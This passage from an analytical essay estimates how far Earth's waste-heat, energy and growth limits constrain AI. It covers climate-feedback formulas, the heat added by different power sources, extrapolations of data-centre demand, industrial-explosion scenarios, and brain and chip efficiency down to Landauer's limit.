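- S is the sunlight arriving at the top of the atmosphere, about 1,360 W/m². The Earth's surface has four times the area of the disc that blocks the light, so the average is S/4, or 340 W/m².
- A is the albedo, the share of sunlight that the planet reflects, about 0.3.
- ε is the share of the surface's infrared radiation that the atmosphere absorbs. The atmosphere sends half of this back down, which is the greenhouse effect.
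- σ is the Stefan–Boltzmann constant, which converts temperature into radiated power.
- T is the surface temperature in kelvin, about 288 K (15 °C).
- Q is the waste heat from human activity, in watts per square metre.

Moving the greenhouse term to the right-hand side gives S/4 × (1 − A) + Q = τσT⁴, where τ stands for 1 − ε/2. If T₀ is the temperature without any waste heat, dividing this equation by the same one with Q set to zero gives (T/T₀)⁴ = 1 + 4Q/((1 − A)S). The greenhouse term τ has cancelled out. For small changes, raising T by 1% raises T⁴ by about 4%, so the formula becomes:

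ΔT/T₀ ≈ Q/((1 − A)S)

Here ΔT is the warming, and the denominator is 0.7 × 1,360, or 952 W/m². One degree is 1/288 of the Earth's temperature in kelvin, so warming the planet by 1 °C takes 952/288, or about 3.3 W/m². Over the Earth's 510 million km², that is roughly 1,700 TW, about 85 times humanity's present energy use.

Waste heat is now only about 0.04 W/m², roughly half the heat that reaches the surface from radioactive decay inside the Earth. By the formula, it warms the planet by about 0.01 °C. The greenhouse gases that people have added trap 2.7 W/m², almost 70 times as much heat. AI's 18 GW would warm the planet by about a hundred-thousandth of a degree. Waste heat can still matter locally, and Balbi and Lingam note that it already noticeably warms dense cities.

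Some recent papers make the problem sound much closer by mixing waste heat with greenhouse warming. *Autocatalytic knowledge dynamics in the AI era* (2026) names heat as the barrier most likely to halt AI's growth first, and cites climate change from greenhouse gases in support. *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration, Part II* (2026) proposes AI's waste heat as a new "planetary boundary", a limit on how far people can safely disturb the Earth. It warns that heat will cross critical thresholds in less than 6.5 years, but it bases this on the Earth's whole energy imbalance, most of which comes from greenhouse gases. Cleaner power stations would reduce that imbalance. They would not remove waste heat, as *Autocatalytic knowledge dynamics in the AI era* correctly notes, but at today's scale waste heat is a very small part of global warming.

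### What climate feedbacks do to the limit

The figure of 1,700 TW is too high because the formula keeps the atmosphere and the albedo fixed while the planet warms. Warmer air holds more water vapour, a greenhouse gas, and melting ice uncovers darker land and sea. Both effects add to the warming, so Balbi and Lingam say their result is best read as an underestimate of it.

They compared their formula with climate simulations of waste heat in the continental United States and western Europe in 2100. With 1.2 W/m² of heat, the formula gave warming of 0.36 °C and the simulations gave 0.44 to 0.54 °C. This is a weak test because winds carry heat out of a region, whereas the formula describes a whole planet.

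Research on carbon dioxide is a better guide to the feedbacks. Doubling its concentration traps about 3.9 W/m², which eventually warms the Earth by about 3 °C, according to climate scientists' central estimate. If waste heat has a similar effect, 1 °C of warming takes only about 1.3 W/m², or some 670 TW. That is still more than 30 times humanity's present energy use.

The limit on acceptable warming is partly a matter of choice. The next table shows how much power would produce each level of warming that Balbi and Lingam discuss, calculated with their full formula. The calculation leaves out feedbacks, so the real figures would probably be lower.

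| Warming | Possible effect | Waste heat |
|---|---|---|
| 6 °C | Worldwide collapse of biodiversity | 10,000 TW |
| 12 °C | Large areas too hot for humans and other mammals | 22,000 TW |
| 42 °C | The planet starts to lose its water | 88,000 TW |

Nachtrieb and Smith set their own heat limit where Earth's average surface temperature reaches the boiling point of water. That works out, from their numbers, to more than 400,000 TW. Their equation leaves out the greenhouse effect. Balbi and Lingam's formula includes it and gives a limit about half as high. Neither figure is much use as a ceiling for humanity, because people would be in desperate trouble at a small fraction of either.

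### Why the source of the power matters

How much a watt of electricity heats the planet depends greatly on its source. All the energy that fission and fusion release is new heat. A nuclear plant with steam turbines turns about a third of its heat into electricity. The rest escapes at the plant, and the electricity becomes heat where people use it, so each watt of electricity adds about 3 watts of heat. Helion plans to draw electricity from its fusion fuel without a steam turbine, which could waste less, but even a perfect plant would add 1 watt of heat for each watt of electricity.

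Power beamed down from solar collectors in orbit has the same drawback, because it brings in energy that would have missed the Earth. Most of the conversion losses would occur in space, so each watt of electricity on the ground would add a little over 1 watt of heat.

Solar panels on Earth add heat only if they are darker than what they cover, because they then absorb light that the ground would have reflected. Balbi and Lingam calculate that perfectly black panels would add heat equal to at most 30% of the sunlight they capture, because the planet already reflects 30% of its sunlight. They count all the captured light as useful power, but real panels turn only about a quarter of it into electricity. This makes the heat added per watt of electricity about four times higher and makes the colour of the ground important.

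The table gives rough figures for panels that reflect 10% of the light and convert 25% into electricity. The desert in this example reflects 35% of the light, grassland 20% and the sea 6%.

| Source | Heat added per watt of electricity |
|---|---|
| Fission or fusion with steam turbines | about 3 W |
| Power beamed from orbit | a little over 1 W |
| Panels on bright desert | about 1 W |
| Panels on grassland | about 0.4 W |
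| Panels on the sea | none |

Solar power therefore has a clear advantage over nuclear power, but the advantage is smallest in bright deserts, where panels would displace the fewest people and farms. These figures also leave out changes in wind, cloud and rainfall. Balbi and Lingam cite some studies in which solar farms warmed their surroundings and others in which they cooled them, and warn that the effects of very large installations are uncertain.

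If power stations covered the Earth's entire surface, as Sutskever imagined, even solar power would overheat the planet. The ground and sea reflect about 7% of the sunlight that reaches Earth. Black panels everywhere would absorb that light too, warming the planet by about 7 °C before any feedbacks.

At more modest scales, heat would limit fusion power, while solar power on the ground would run short of land first. Suppose that people accepted 1 °C of extra warming from their energy use, which corresponds to about 670 TW of heat with feedbacks. Steam-driven fusion could then supply about 220 TW of electricity, however much deuterium remained in the sea. Solar panels on grassland could supply about 1,700 TW for the same amount of heat, but at 10 acres per megawatt they would need almost half of the world's land. Either source could support thousands of times as much AI as exists today.

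People could also raise the heat limit by reflecting more sunlight. Increasing the Earth's albedo from 0.30 to 0.31 would offset about 3.4 W/m², roughly the heat from 1,700 TW. Balbi and Lingam mention reflective particles in the atmosphere and sunshades in space, but note that both raise serious environmental, political and ethical problems. A sunshade would also leave less light for solar panels. Han, Kataman-Kustwan and Bezryadin (2026), in *Competition for Survival and the Law of Maximum Entropy Production*, suggest moving energy-hungry work such as AI into space instead, where radiators could shed the heat. This would help only if the computers themselves were in space, because power collected in orbit and sent to data centres on Earth would still become heat on Earth.

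## Growth models: when demand would reach Earth's limits

Earth could support thousands of times as much AI as exists today. The limit premise therefore depends on whether, and how soon, demand would grow enough to use all that capacity. Forecasters who study data centres closely look only five or ten years ahead. Estimating when demand would reach Earth's limits requires extrapolating a growth rate far beyond that, and the resulting date depends largely on the rate chosen.

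### Forecasts to 2030 and 2035

The IEA expects the world's data centres to use about 950 TWh in 2030, an average of 108 GW. That is roughly double the 485 TWh of 2025 and about 3% of the world's electricity. It expects AI-focused centres to triple their use over the same period, to an average of about 53 GW. Like the agency's estimates of current use, the forecast relies on server shipments. Analysts can predict these fairly well from orders and factory plans for a few years, but not for decades.

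The IEA's *Energy demand from AI* sets out four cases for 2035. It gives the Base Case only through its ratio to the highest case.

| Case | What happens | Use in 2035 | Average power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headwinds | AI spreads slowly, and efficiency gains cancel growth after 2030 | about 700 TWh | 80 GW |
| High Efficiency | Demand follows the Base Case, but equipment and software improve faster | about 970 TWh | 110 GW |
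| Base | Current trends and shortages continue | just under 1,200 TWh | about 135 GW |
| Lift-Off | AI spreads faster and suppliers keep up | over 1,700 TWh | nearly 200 GW |

Even the Lift-Off Case comes to about 1% of the energy humanity uses now. In its 2026 update, the IEA kept its central projection close to this path. It now thinks shortages make very fast growth before 2030 less likely, but it sees a chance that demand after 2030 will exceed its earlier projections.

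The agency's *World Energy Outlook*, published in November 2026, has main scenarios for the whole energy system that are close to last year's, according to Evans (2026), in *IEA: ‘Largest energy shock in history’ is ‘turbocharging’ electrification*. *IEA拉响能源“需求警报”* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 金融界, reports that fewer than 100 large AI projects would together need 50 GW, about as much as Britain's peak demand. It also reports that the agency now monitors 93 such projects by satellite and has seen capacity grow tenfold in two years. But new sites start from almost nothing, so their growth is a poor guide to growth in total demand.

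Epoch AI and EPRI, an American research institute for the electricity industry, forecast the power used by the largest single training run. The computing used in such runs grows four- to fivefold each year. Power grows more slowly, because chips do about 26% to 40% more computing per watt each year and developers can spread the computing over longer runs. Many runs already take over 100 days, and developers don't want to wait much longer for results, so Epoch and EPRI expect durations to grow by only 10% to 20% a year. If computing grows 4.5-fold, efficiency by 40% and duration by 15%, power multiplies by 4.5 ÷ (1.4 × 1.15), or about 2.8, each year. Epoch and EPRI also extended the past trend in power directly, which gives a factor of 2.2 a year. Together, these methods put the largest run in 2030 at between 4 and 16 GW.

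Recent construction makes a training run of 4 to 16 GW in 2030 look attainable. The largest data centre passed 1 GW in 2026, so if one run used all of a data centre that size, the power of the largest run would have to grow by only 1.4 to 2 times a year to reach that range. But nobody has shown that any run uses a whole data centre, and Epoch AI did not model whether suppliers could provide that much power. A run could also draw on several data centres, as Google DeepMind's runs have.

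In the same forecast, a total AI capacity of more than 100 GW is "plausible" by 2030. That may be too low, since capacity was already about 30 GW at the end of 2025 and two more yearly doublings would take it to 120 GW by the end of 2027. Capacity could pass 100 GW by 2030 and still be consistent with the IEA's average of 53 GW, but only if much of the equipment stood idle or ran below full power.

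### The Nachtrieb and Smith model

The fullest recent calculation of when growth would carry humanity past the Earth's limits comes from Nachtrieb and Smith. They assume that demand grows at a constant rate:

D(t) = D(0) × e^(rt)

D(0) is energy use today, r is the growth rate and t is the number of years from now. Demand reaches a limit L when D(0) × e^(rt) = L. Dividing both sides by D(0) and taking the natural logarithm gives rt = ln(L/D(0)), so:

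t = ln(L/D(0)) / r

In the model, demand starts at D(0) = 633 EJ a year, which is all human energy use. The sunlight that reaches the Earth is about 5.5 million EJ a year, or 8,650 times as much. The natural logarithm of 8,650 is 9.07, so at 15% growth a year, demand would match the sunlight in 9.07/0.15, or about 60 years.

A stock of fuel needs a slightly different formula because the limit is on total consumption. Consumption over t years adds up to D(0)/r × (e^(rt) − 1), so a stock R runs out after ln(rR/D(0) + 1)/r years. The deuterium in the oceans would last 25 billion years at today's rate of energy use, but only about 150 years with 15% annual growth.

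The table gives the years to each of their limits, rounded, at three of the growth rates they consider.

| Limit | 1% growth | 3% growth | 15% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sunlight reaching the Earth | 910 | 300 | 60 |
| Waste heat brings the surface to 100 °C | 1,000 | 330 | 67 |
| The oceans' deuterium runs out | 1,900 | 680 | 150 |
| The Sun's whole output | 3,100 | 1,000 | 200 |
| Expansion to other stars reaches the speed of light | 4,400 | 1,300 | 240 |

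In the last row, a civilisation already uses all of the Sun's output and is adding other stars. The number of stars within its reach grows with the cube of its radius, so for energy use to grow at a rate r, the radius has to grow at r/3. At 15% a year, the edge would have to move at the speed of light once it was 20 light-years out. Growth at that rate would then have to stop, with most of the galaxy still unexplored.

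Nachtrieb and Smith write that if AI-driven growth continues, "building solar collection in space is the obvious next step". Smith's employer, Blue Origin, would profit from that step, and the paper cites the company's rockets as a sign that engineers are catching up with the idea. The paper's algebra is still correct, as anyone can check with a calculator, but the numbers that go into it are doubtful.

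### Recalculating the dates

The headline results apply a 15% annual growth rate for data centres to all the energy humanity uses. The energy used by cars, steelworks and heating would have to grow that fast too, and world energy use would double in under five years. It grew by about 2.1% a year between 1964 and 2024. Electricity demand is growing faster than total energy use, but the IEA forecasts that it will grow by only 3.6% a year until 2030, according to Down To Earth's *Global electricity demand set to surge through 2030*.

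Nachtrieb and Smith also write that AI used 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024, but that figure covers all data centres. AI-focused centres accounted for only about a third of data centres' electricity use even in 2025. Nachtrieb and Smith describe 15% as the growth rate of the past five years, based on a series for data centre capacity. But the IEA found that data centres' electricity use grew by 12% a year over the five years to 2024, and it forecasts 15% a year for 2024 to 2030.

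Starting from all human energy use makes the limits look too close, while assuming 15% annual growth makes them look too distant, because AI's own electricity use has recently grown much faster. The next table repeats the calculation with other starting points and rates. It also adds a lower limit of 670 TW, roughly the waste heat that would warm the Earth by 1 °C once climate feedbacks had taken effect.

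| Starting point | Growth | Years to 670 TW | Years to all sunlight reaching the Earth | Years to the Sun's whole output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All human energy use, 20 TW | 2.1% a year | 160 | 420 | 1,400 |
| All human energy use, 20 TW | 15% a year | 23 | 60 | 200 |
| All data centres, 55 GW | 15% a year | 63 | 100 | 240 |
| AI-focused data centres, 18 GW | tripling every five years | 48 | 73 | 170 |
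| AI-focused data centres, 18 GW | 50% a year | 26 | 40 | 93 |
| Capacity of AI chips, 30 GW | doubling every year | 14 | 22 | 53 |

The rows with 15% follow Nachtrieb and Smith in compounding continuously. Compounding once a year instead would make those times about 7% longer.

With the correct starting point for data centres, demand growing at 15% a year would match the sunlight reaching Earth in about 100 years, not 60. If AI capacity kept doubling every year from 30 GW, it would reach that level in the 23rd year, before 2050. Each row extends a published trend or forecast, yet the dates for matching the sunlight differ by up to four centuries, and the dates for matching the Sun's whole output differ by more than thirteen centuries.

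Later in the paper, Nachtrieb and Smith run a computer simulation that treats AI separately, with 15% growth for AI and 2% for everything else. In this simulation, solar panels cover the Earth's surface around 2100, and the deuterium runs out around 2200. They expect AI to use as much electricity as the rest of the world by about 2050, though their growth rates put that in the second half of the 2050s.

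### Why the growth rate matters so much

The limit enters the formula only through its logarithm. At 15% growth, a limit ten times higher delays the date by ln(10)/0.15, or about 15 years, whatever the original limit. With yearly doubling, the delay is just over three years. The date therefore changes little if solar panels convert 33% of the light instead of 25%, or if the planet can shed 1,500 TW of heat instead of 1,000 TW.

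The formula divides by the growth rate, so halving the rate doubles the time. In the IEA's Base Case, data centres' electricity use grows by about 15% a year until 2030, but the 2035 figures imply growth of only about 4% a year after that. At 4%, demand would take about 350 years from 2030 to match the sunlight. The same forecast can therefore support very different dates. Extending the 15% rate gives a date around 2125, while extending the 4% rate gives one around 2380.

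Recent growth figures don't show which rate will last. Many technologies follow an S-shaped curve, growing almost exponentially at first and levelling off as they approach some maximum. In the standard version, the logistic curve, the growth rate is r × (1 − D/K), where r is the starting rate, D is current demand and K is the level at which growth ends. If data centres' demand will level off at 5 TW, a quarter of humanity's present energy use, their current demand of 55 GW is about 1% of the maximum, and a growth rate that started at 15% would now be 14.8%. If the maximum were instead all the sunlight that reaches the Earth, the rate would still be 15.0%. Nobody could detect that difference, because the measured rate varies far more from year to year (it was 17% in 2025).

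This kind of extrapolation can show that steady compound growth soon reaches any fixed limit, and how long a given growth rate would have to continue to get there. At 15% a year, data centres' power use would have to double every 4.6 years, nearly 22 times in a row. Whether it will depends on chips, money and customers, which the formula leaves out. Nachtrieb and Smith assume the growth rates, even in their simulation.

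The paper's last limit also weakens the case that humanity would have to leave Earth. If 15% growth continued, leaving would give humanity about 140 more years before it used all the Sun's output, and other stars would add about 30. The paper concludes that civilisation must eventually reconcile its desire for perpetual growth with physical limits. If so, growth could end while everyone is still on Earth.

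### What could stop the growth

Nachtrieb and Smith name four things that could slow AI down before it reaches any physical limit: more expensive electricity, better efficiency, a shift from training to inference, and a shortage of human-written text for training, which may run out by 2032. The last two now look like weak constraints. AI agents have made inference use more power, and a lack of new text would not stop people from using existing models. Developers also increasingly train models by having them attempt problems and rewarding good results, which takes a lot of computing but little new text. Efficiency could matter much more in the long run, although so far it has not stopped total energy use from rising.

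Expensive electricity would slow AI's growth less than one might expect, because power is a small part of what AI costs. An advanced AI data centre costs $40,000 to $50,000 per kilowatt of capacity, five to ten times as much as a nuclear power station. If its equipment lasts five years, the data centre costs about $9,000 a year per kilowatt. Electricity at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour adds about $700 a year. A tenfold rise in the electricity price would raise the total by only about two-thirds.

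Capital is likely to run short long before demand reaches Earth's limits. If capacity doubled every year from 30 GW, companies would have to add about 480 GW in 2030 alone. At present costs that would take more than $20 trillion, over a sixth of the world's current annual economic output. The capacity added in 2033 would cost more than that entire output. Yearly doubling therefore can't last ten years unless data centres become far cheaper or the economy grows faster than it ever has.

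The biggest technology companies invested more than $400 billion in 2025, and the IEA expects that figure to rise by another 75% in 2026. Five of them now spend more than the whole world invests in producing oil and gas. According to the agency, data centres have become too expensive for companies to fund on their own, so the pace of building depends on how willing investors are to finance them.

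Chip production also limits growth. Until the end of 2027, factories can make enough advanced memory for about 25 GW of new AI servers a year. Going from 60 GW to 120 GW in 2027 would take about twice that much memory, even after allowing for the power used by cooling and other equipment. New factories take about two years to open, so this shortage will delay growth but probably not end it. Local opposition can also delay projects. In the United States, it blocked or delayed 20 data centres worth $98 billion in one quarter of 2025.

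Over several decades, the most important question may be whether customers run out of uses for more computing. If each of the world's eight billion people had an AI working for them day and night on one H100 chip, drawing about 1 kW, the total would be 8 TW. That is more than twice the world's present electricity supply but far below the Earth's limits. Each person would need more than 80 such chips to reach 670 TW, and over 20,000 to use all the sunlight. It is hard to imagine what anyone would personally do with that many, so demand on that scale would have to come mainly from AI systems working on research or from a much larger industrial economy.

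### An industrial explosion

The IEA does not foresee such an economy. It calculates that faster economic growth from AI would raise world energy demand by only 1% to 4% in 2035, because the benefits would go mostly to office work in rich countries, where extra output takes little energy. That forecast is reasonable for AI that writes reports and software, but AI that could also run mines, factories and building sites might raise demand much more.

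Forethought, a research group that studies the long-term effects of AI, estimates in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that the amount of research AI systems can do grows about 25-fold each year. If that continues after they match human researchers, they could produce a century of technological progress in less than ten years, followed by rapid industrial growth. Most of the 25-fold growth in research would not itself require more power, because a factor of 10 comes from running models more efficiently and only a factor of 2.5 from adding computers.

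Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) describes how factories could catch up. At first, AI would direct human workers, perhaps through phones with cameras and microphones, and raise physical output about tenfold. Robots would then take over the physical work, including the work of making more robots. The note estimates how fast they could double in two ways:

- American manufacturers each year produce about half the value of their buildings and machines. If all that output went into new buildings and machines, they could double in about two years, and better management by AI might cut that to one year or less.
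- A humanoid robot that cost $100,000 and worked day and night could do work worth $240,000 a year, so it would pay for itself in five months. Building new factories, and building them in a hurry, would cost extra, which brings this estimate back to about a year as well.

After that, the pace would quicken as robots became cheaper to make. Forethought suggests that doubling times could eventually fall to weeks or days, because rats can double their numbers in about six weeks and fruit flies in days. It calls this a rough research note, and the comparison with flies is the roughest part. A commenter on *The industrial explosion*, the version on the forum LessWrong, objected that solar-powered factories could not copy themselves that quickly because of the energy required. Today's panels take roughly a year to produce as much energy as went into making them. Even if all their output went into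 making new panels, their number would take around eight months to double.

The most careful estimate comes from *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026). Binder, who works for the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, assumes that somebody has built artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the work humans do at a competitive cost. He uses government tables showing what each of 402 American industries bought from the others in 2017. He applies a method devised by the mathematician John von Neumann to calculate the fastest rate at which all these industries could expand together if machines did all the work. He finds that output could double about once a year, or in well under two years after allowing for the time it takes to build things.

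He has a good explanation for why this is so much faster than today's economy, which takes decades to double. People now consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. Building many more factories would be pointless because nobody could staff them. If factories could also make their own workers, nearly all output could go into further growth. Even if half went to people instead, output would still double every 20 months.

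Electricity supply would grow slowly at first, because power stations take a lot of capital and the world already has so many of them. Binder expects supply to double in about four years and again in another two. If the whole world followed that path, it would have about 13 TW of electricity six years after AGI arrived. Yearly doublings from then on would bring it to 670 TW about 12 years after AGI, and to the power of all the sunlight reaching the Earth after about 20. He estimates that an economy that avoided fossil fuels would double closer to every two years, in which case it would reach those levels after about 17 and 33 years.

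Faster economic growth is the best answer to the objection about capital. Data centres worth more than the world's current annual output are unaffordable today, but an economy a hundred times larger could afford them. Faster growth also means that a limit centuries away at today's rates could come within one lifetime.

But tables from 2017 are a poor guide to the later doublings, because they describe an economy with plenty of spare land and no need to worry about its waste heat. Ten doublings would make industry about a thousand times larger, and by then land would be scarce and waste heat would be a problem. Binder argues, fairly convincingly, that among minerals and fuels only cheap oil would run out early. He expects new technology to speed growth up further after a few doublings. It might, but it might also let people get more out of each unit of energy. All of this growth depends on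 AGI and capable robots, which he says do not exist yet.

He estimates that raising everyone to the living standards of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. If energy use rose in proportion, a tenfold increase would bring it to about 200 TW, well below 670 TW, so everyone could probably live at that standard within Earth's limits.

Binder expects growth to continue anyway because countries compete. A country that turned the robots away would soon have much less industry and a much weaker army than one that let them in. He concludes that stopping the process would be very hard, even if the United States and China both agreed to try. That is plausible for the first few doublings, when growth mostly benefits the country that has it. Later, a country that kept doubling its energy use would heat other countries' land as well as its own, which would give them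 much stronger reasons to make it stop.

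## How little energy intelligence could need: the physics of computing

All these growth paths assume that more intelligence takes much more power. Today's AI uses a lot, but a human brain uses very little, and the laws of physics would allow a computer to use far less than a brain. The efficiency premise therefore depends on how close engineers can get to the physical limits, and on what people would do with the energy they saved.

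### A brain on 20 watts

An adult human brain uses about 400 kilocalories a day, or roughly 20 W, according to *The Natural Science Underlying Big History*. Human-level intelligence can therefore run on the power of a small light bulb. The brains of the most able scientists use about as much as anyone else's, so greater ability among humans doesn't seem to take noticeably more power.

Evolution probably did not find the most intelligent machine that can run on 20 W, though the brain does not prove that a superintelligence could run on so little. A brain has to fit through the birth canal and run on the food a person can find. Its cells also take about a thousandth of a second to signal each other, while a chip can switch more than a billion times a second.

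Comparing a brain with a chip requires an estimate of how much computing the brain does. Researchers usually express this in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s), where an operation is one sum or multiplication. The best-known estimate is from Carlsmith (2020), who consulted more than 30 experts for *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* He mainly estimated how many operations it would take to imitate the brain's signalling. A brain has perhaps 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the junctions where one nerve cell passes signals to another. If each passes on between 0.1 and 1 signals a second, and imitating a signal takes 1 to 100 operations, the total is between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

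He also made estimates for the whole brain by scaling up from parts of the nervous system that computers can already imitate fairly well, such as the retina. He gave these estimates less weight because nobody knows how typical those parts are. Overall, he thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would be enough to match the brain, and gave a less than 10% chance that it would take more than 10²¹.

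Carlsmith's estimate assumes the right software, which may be very hard to write or train. He also warns that he is not a neuroscientist, and that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have leaned towards low numbers. Other estimates are higher. *Physical principles for scalable neural recording* cites at least 10¹⁷ by one definition, and Ma and Guo (2026), in *Highly energy-efficient information-handling dynamics of the brain*, estimate 6 × 10¹⁸. They simulated groups of up to thousands of nerve cells and extrapolated to all 86 billion, so the figure depends heavily on their model.

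### The same work on today's chips

Nvidia's H100 chip performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers and draws 700 W. Epoch AI estimates that the rest of the data centre multiplies this by about 2.44, bringing the total to about 1.7 kW per chip. (Handmer's figure of a kilowatt per chip includes less overhead.) If 10¹⁵ operations a second is enough to match a brain, the chip, with its overhead, needs 85 times as much power as a brain.

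All eight billion human brains use about 160 GW. The same number of H100s would need about 14 TW, or 70% of the energy humanity now uses for everything. Nvidia's newer B200 does roughly 1.6 times as much per watt, which would bring the total down to about 9 TW. The answer changes enormously with the estimate for the brain:

| FLOP/s to match one brain | Power for one, on H100s | Power for eight billion |
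|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ (low end of Carlsmith's range) | 17 W | 0.14 TW |
| 10¹⁵ (his central figure) | 1.7 kW | 14 TW |
| 10¹⁷ (high end of his range) | 170 kW | 1,400 TW |
| 6 × 10¹⁸ (Ma and Guo) | 11 MW | 85,000 TW |
| 10²¹ (under 10% chance of needing more) | 1.7 GW | 14 million TW |

In the first row, the chips already use slightly less power than the brains they match. In the third row, their waste heat would warm the Earth by about 2 °C once climate feedbacks took effect. In the last row, they would need 80 times the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

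These figures cover only arithmetic and assume that every chip works at full speed. Real programs rarely reach full speed because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. The 30 GW of AI chips that existed at the end of 2025 could do the arithmetic of about 18 million brains by the central estimate, but they did not amount to a superintelligence. Either the central estimate is too low, or the software was not good enough, or both.

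### The argument that superintelligence must be power-hungry

Stiefel and Coggan (2023), in *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence*, reach a far higher figure than any reasonable reading of the table would suggest for a single system. They multiply four numbers:

E = E_brain × f × G × s

- E_brain is the power of a human brain, which they put at 12 W.
- f is the number of times more energy a computer needs than a brain for the same computation.
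- G is the number of people whose combined intelligence the system has to match.
- s is the factor by which it has to surpass them.

Stiefel and Coggan base f on a very detailed simulation of brain tissue by the Blue Brain Project in Switzerland. Simulating 10 million mouse nerve cells took 270 kW, and one second of brain activity took more than eight hours to compute. Scaled up to the 100 billion cells of a human brain, the simulation would need 2.7 GW and would still run about 30,000 times too slowly. Correcting for the speed gives 80 TW for one brain. Their f is four times the value these figures give, because they treat 2.7 GW as 900 million times 12 W when it is 225 million times.

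Stiefel and Coggan set s at 3 because a chimpanzee's brain is about a third the size of a human's. The equation then gives 970 TW for a system that surpasses one person, and 7.8 × 10²⁴ W, or 2% of the Sun's output, for one that surpasses all eight billion people together. They conclude that superintelligence is very unlikely on present hardware. Someone who was sure it was coming anyway could use the same numbers to argue that it would need a Dyson swarm.

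The weak point is f, because a detailed simulation tracks the chemistry and electricity of living cells, and there is little reason to believe a machine has to do this to think. A pocket calculator multiplies better than any person without simulating nerve cells. Stiefel and Coggan accept that a machine need not copy the brain's structure, but they insist it must carry out the same amount of computation, and they doubt clever programming can avoid this.

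AI's progress since 2023 counts against them. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, a quarter of new mathematics preprints in August 2026 acknowledged using AI, and 6% credited it with a substantial research contribution. All the world's AI systems were then running on tens of gigawatts, a small fraction of the 80 TW that one simulated brain would take. These systems still lacked some human abilities, but they contributed to mathematical research using far less power than that.

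The other two factors are also doubtful. A system can far exceed the best humans at almost every task without doing the work of eight billion people at once. Comparing humans with chimpanzees also suggests that intelligence needs little energy, since our extra brain tissue uses little more than 12 W. The same equation gives about 5 kW with Carlsmith's central estimate, a 20 W brain, f = 85, G = 1 and s = 3.

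### The least energy a computation can take

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer, who worked at IBM, showed that erasing information must release heat. A bit can be 0 or 1. Erasing it means setting it to 0 whatever it was before, so two possible states become one. The computer's entropy, a measure of how many states it could be in, falls by k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant. Total entropy can't fall, so the surroundings have to gain at least as much, and at temperature T this takes heat of at least:

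E = kT ln 2

At room temperature, 300 K, this is 1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693, or about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. One watt would erase about 350 billion billion bits every second.

The minimum energy needed to erase a bit falls with temperature, which is why some writers imagine civilisations waiting for the universe to get colder. Refrigerating a computer on Earth would not save energy. At half of room temperature, measured in kelvin, the computer could erase a bit for half the energy, but even a perfect refrigerator would use the saved energy to pump out the heat.

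Carlsmith used Landauer's limit to check his estimates for the brain. At body temperature, 20 W could erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second, so the brain can't do more operations than that if each one erases at least one bit. He did not think the argument airtight, because a brain might compute without erasing much, but several of the experts he consulted were confident that the true number of operations was lower.

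Ma and Guo believe that the brain uses only 1.26 times the minimum power for its computing and communication. If they are right, no machine that erases information as the brain does could do the same computation on much less power. But their result depends on a very high estimate of how much the brain computes, and a lower estimate would put the brain much further above the minimum. A different, shorter computation could also produce the same behaviour.

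### Why real chips use far more

*Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) estimates that a circuit for multiplying two 16-bit numbers needs about 4,800 transistors, of which perhaps a tenth switch during each operation. (CMOS is the standard technology for making chips.) If each switch erased one bit at Landauer's limit, an operation would take about 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁸ joules. The H100 uses 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules, half a million times as much. At the limit, a brain-equivalent running at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would need about 0.0014 watts, and eight billion of them would need 11 MW, less than many data centres draw today.

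Nobody knows how to build such a computer, and part of the gap comes from the need for reliability. Heat jostles the electrons in a chip, so a bit held by an energy barrier near Landauer's limit would flip at random. Ho and colleagues estimate that a reliable transistor needs 10 to 100 times that energy. Ordinary chips then lose this energy as heat each time a transistor switches.

Most of the rest goes into moving data. A chip contains kilometres of tiny wires, and charging a wire takes energy in proportion to its length and to the square of the voltage. Shrinking transistors has barely reduced the energy needed per centimetre of wire. Fetching data from a separate memory chip takes even more energy. According to *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs*, adding two 32-bit numbers may take 20 femtojoules (a femtojoule is 10⁻¹⁵ joules), while fetching them from memory takes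 about 64,000 times as much. The brain avoids much of this energy use because it stores memories in the same synapses that process signals.

### How much better ordinary chips can get

To estimate the best that ordinary chips could do, Ho and colleagues set a plausible range for each factor that determines energy use: the energy per switch, the number of switches, and the length, number, capacitance and voltage of the wires. They repeatedly drew random values from these ranges and calculated the resulting efficiency. The typical result was about 200 times the efficiency of the H100. The uncertainty is roughly a factor of five in either direction, so the true figure could easily be 40 times or 1,000 times.

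By Carlsmith's central estimate, a 200-fold improvement in energy efficiency would be enough to match the brain. If cooling and other overheads shrank in proportion, computing at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would then take about 8 W, and eight billion brain-equivalents would need less than 70 GW. If each brain-equivalent required 10¹⁷ FLOP/s instead, the total would be almost 7 TW.

Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) finds that the energy efficiency of the best AI chips has doubled about every two years. If that continues, by about 2038 chips will be 200 times as efficient as the H100, which came out in 2022. The trend may be slower. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) repeats the 40% figure but also gives a doubling time of 2.7 years, which is 29% a year and would move the date to about 2043. It reports that the B200 of 2024 does three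 times as much computation per watt as the A100 of 2020, or about 32% more each year.

One source of improvement has nearly run out. Developers found that AI works well with less precise numbers, so chips went from using 32 bits per number to 8 or 4. Halving the bits roughly doubles a chip's speed, but there is little or no room to go below 4.

Ho and colleagues left out several technologies that could go beyond their limit, including chips that compute with light, chips that store data where they process it, and chips that avoid erasing information.

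### Computing without erasing

Landauer's limit applies only to erasing information. An AND gate, one of the basic circuits of a computer, takes two bits and returns 1 if both are 1, and 0 otherwise. Three different inputs give 0, so when the gate returns 0 it has erased the information about which one it received. A reversible gate keeps enough information in its output that the input can always be recovered.

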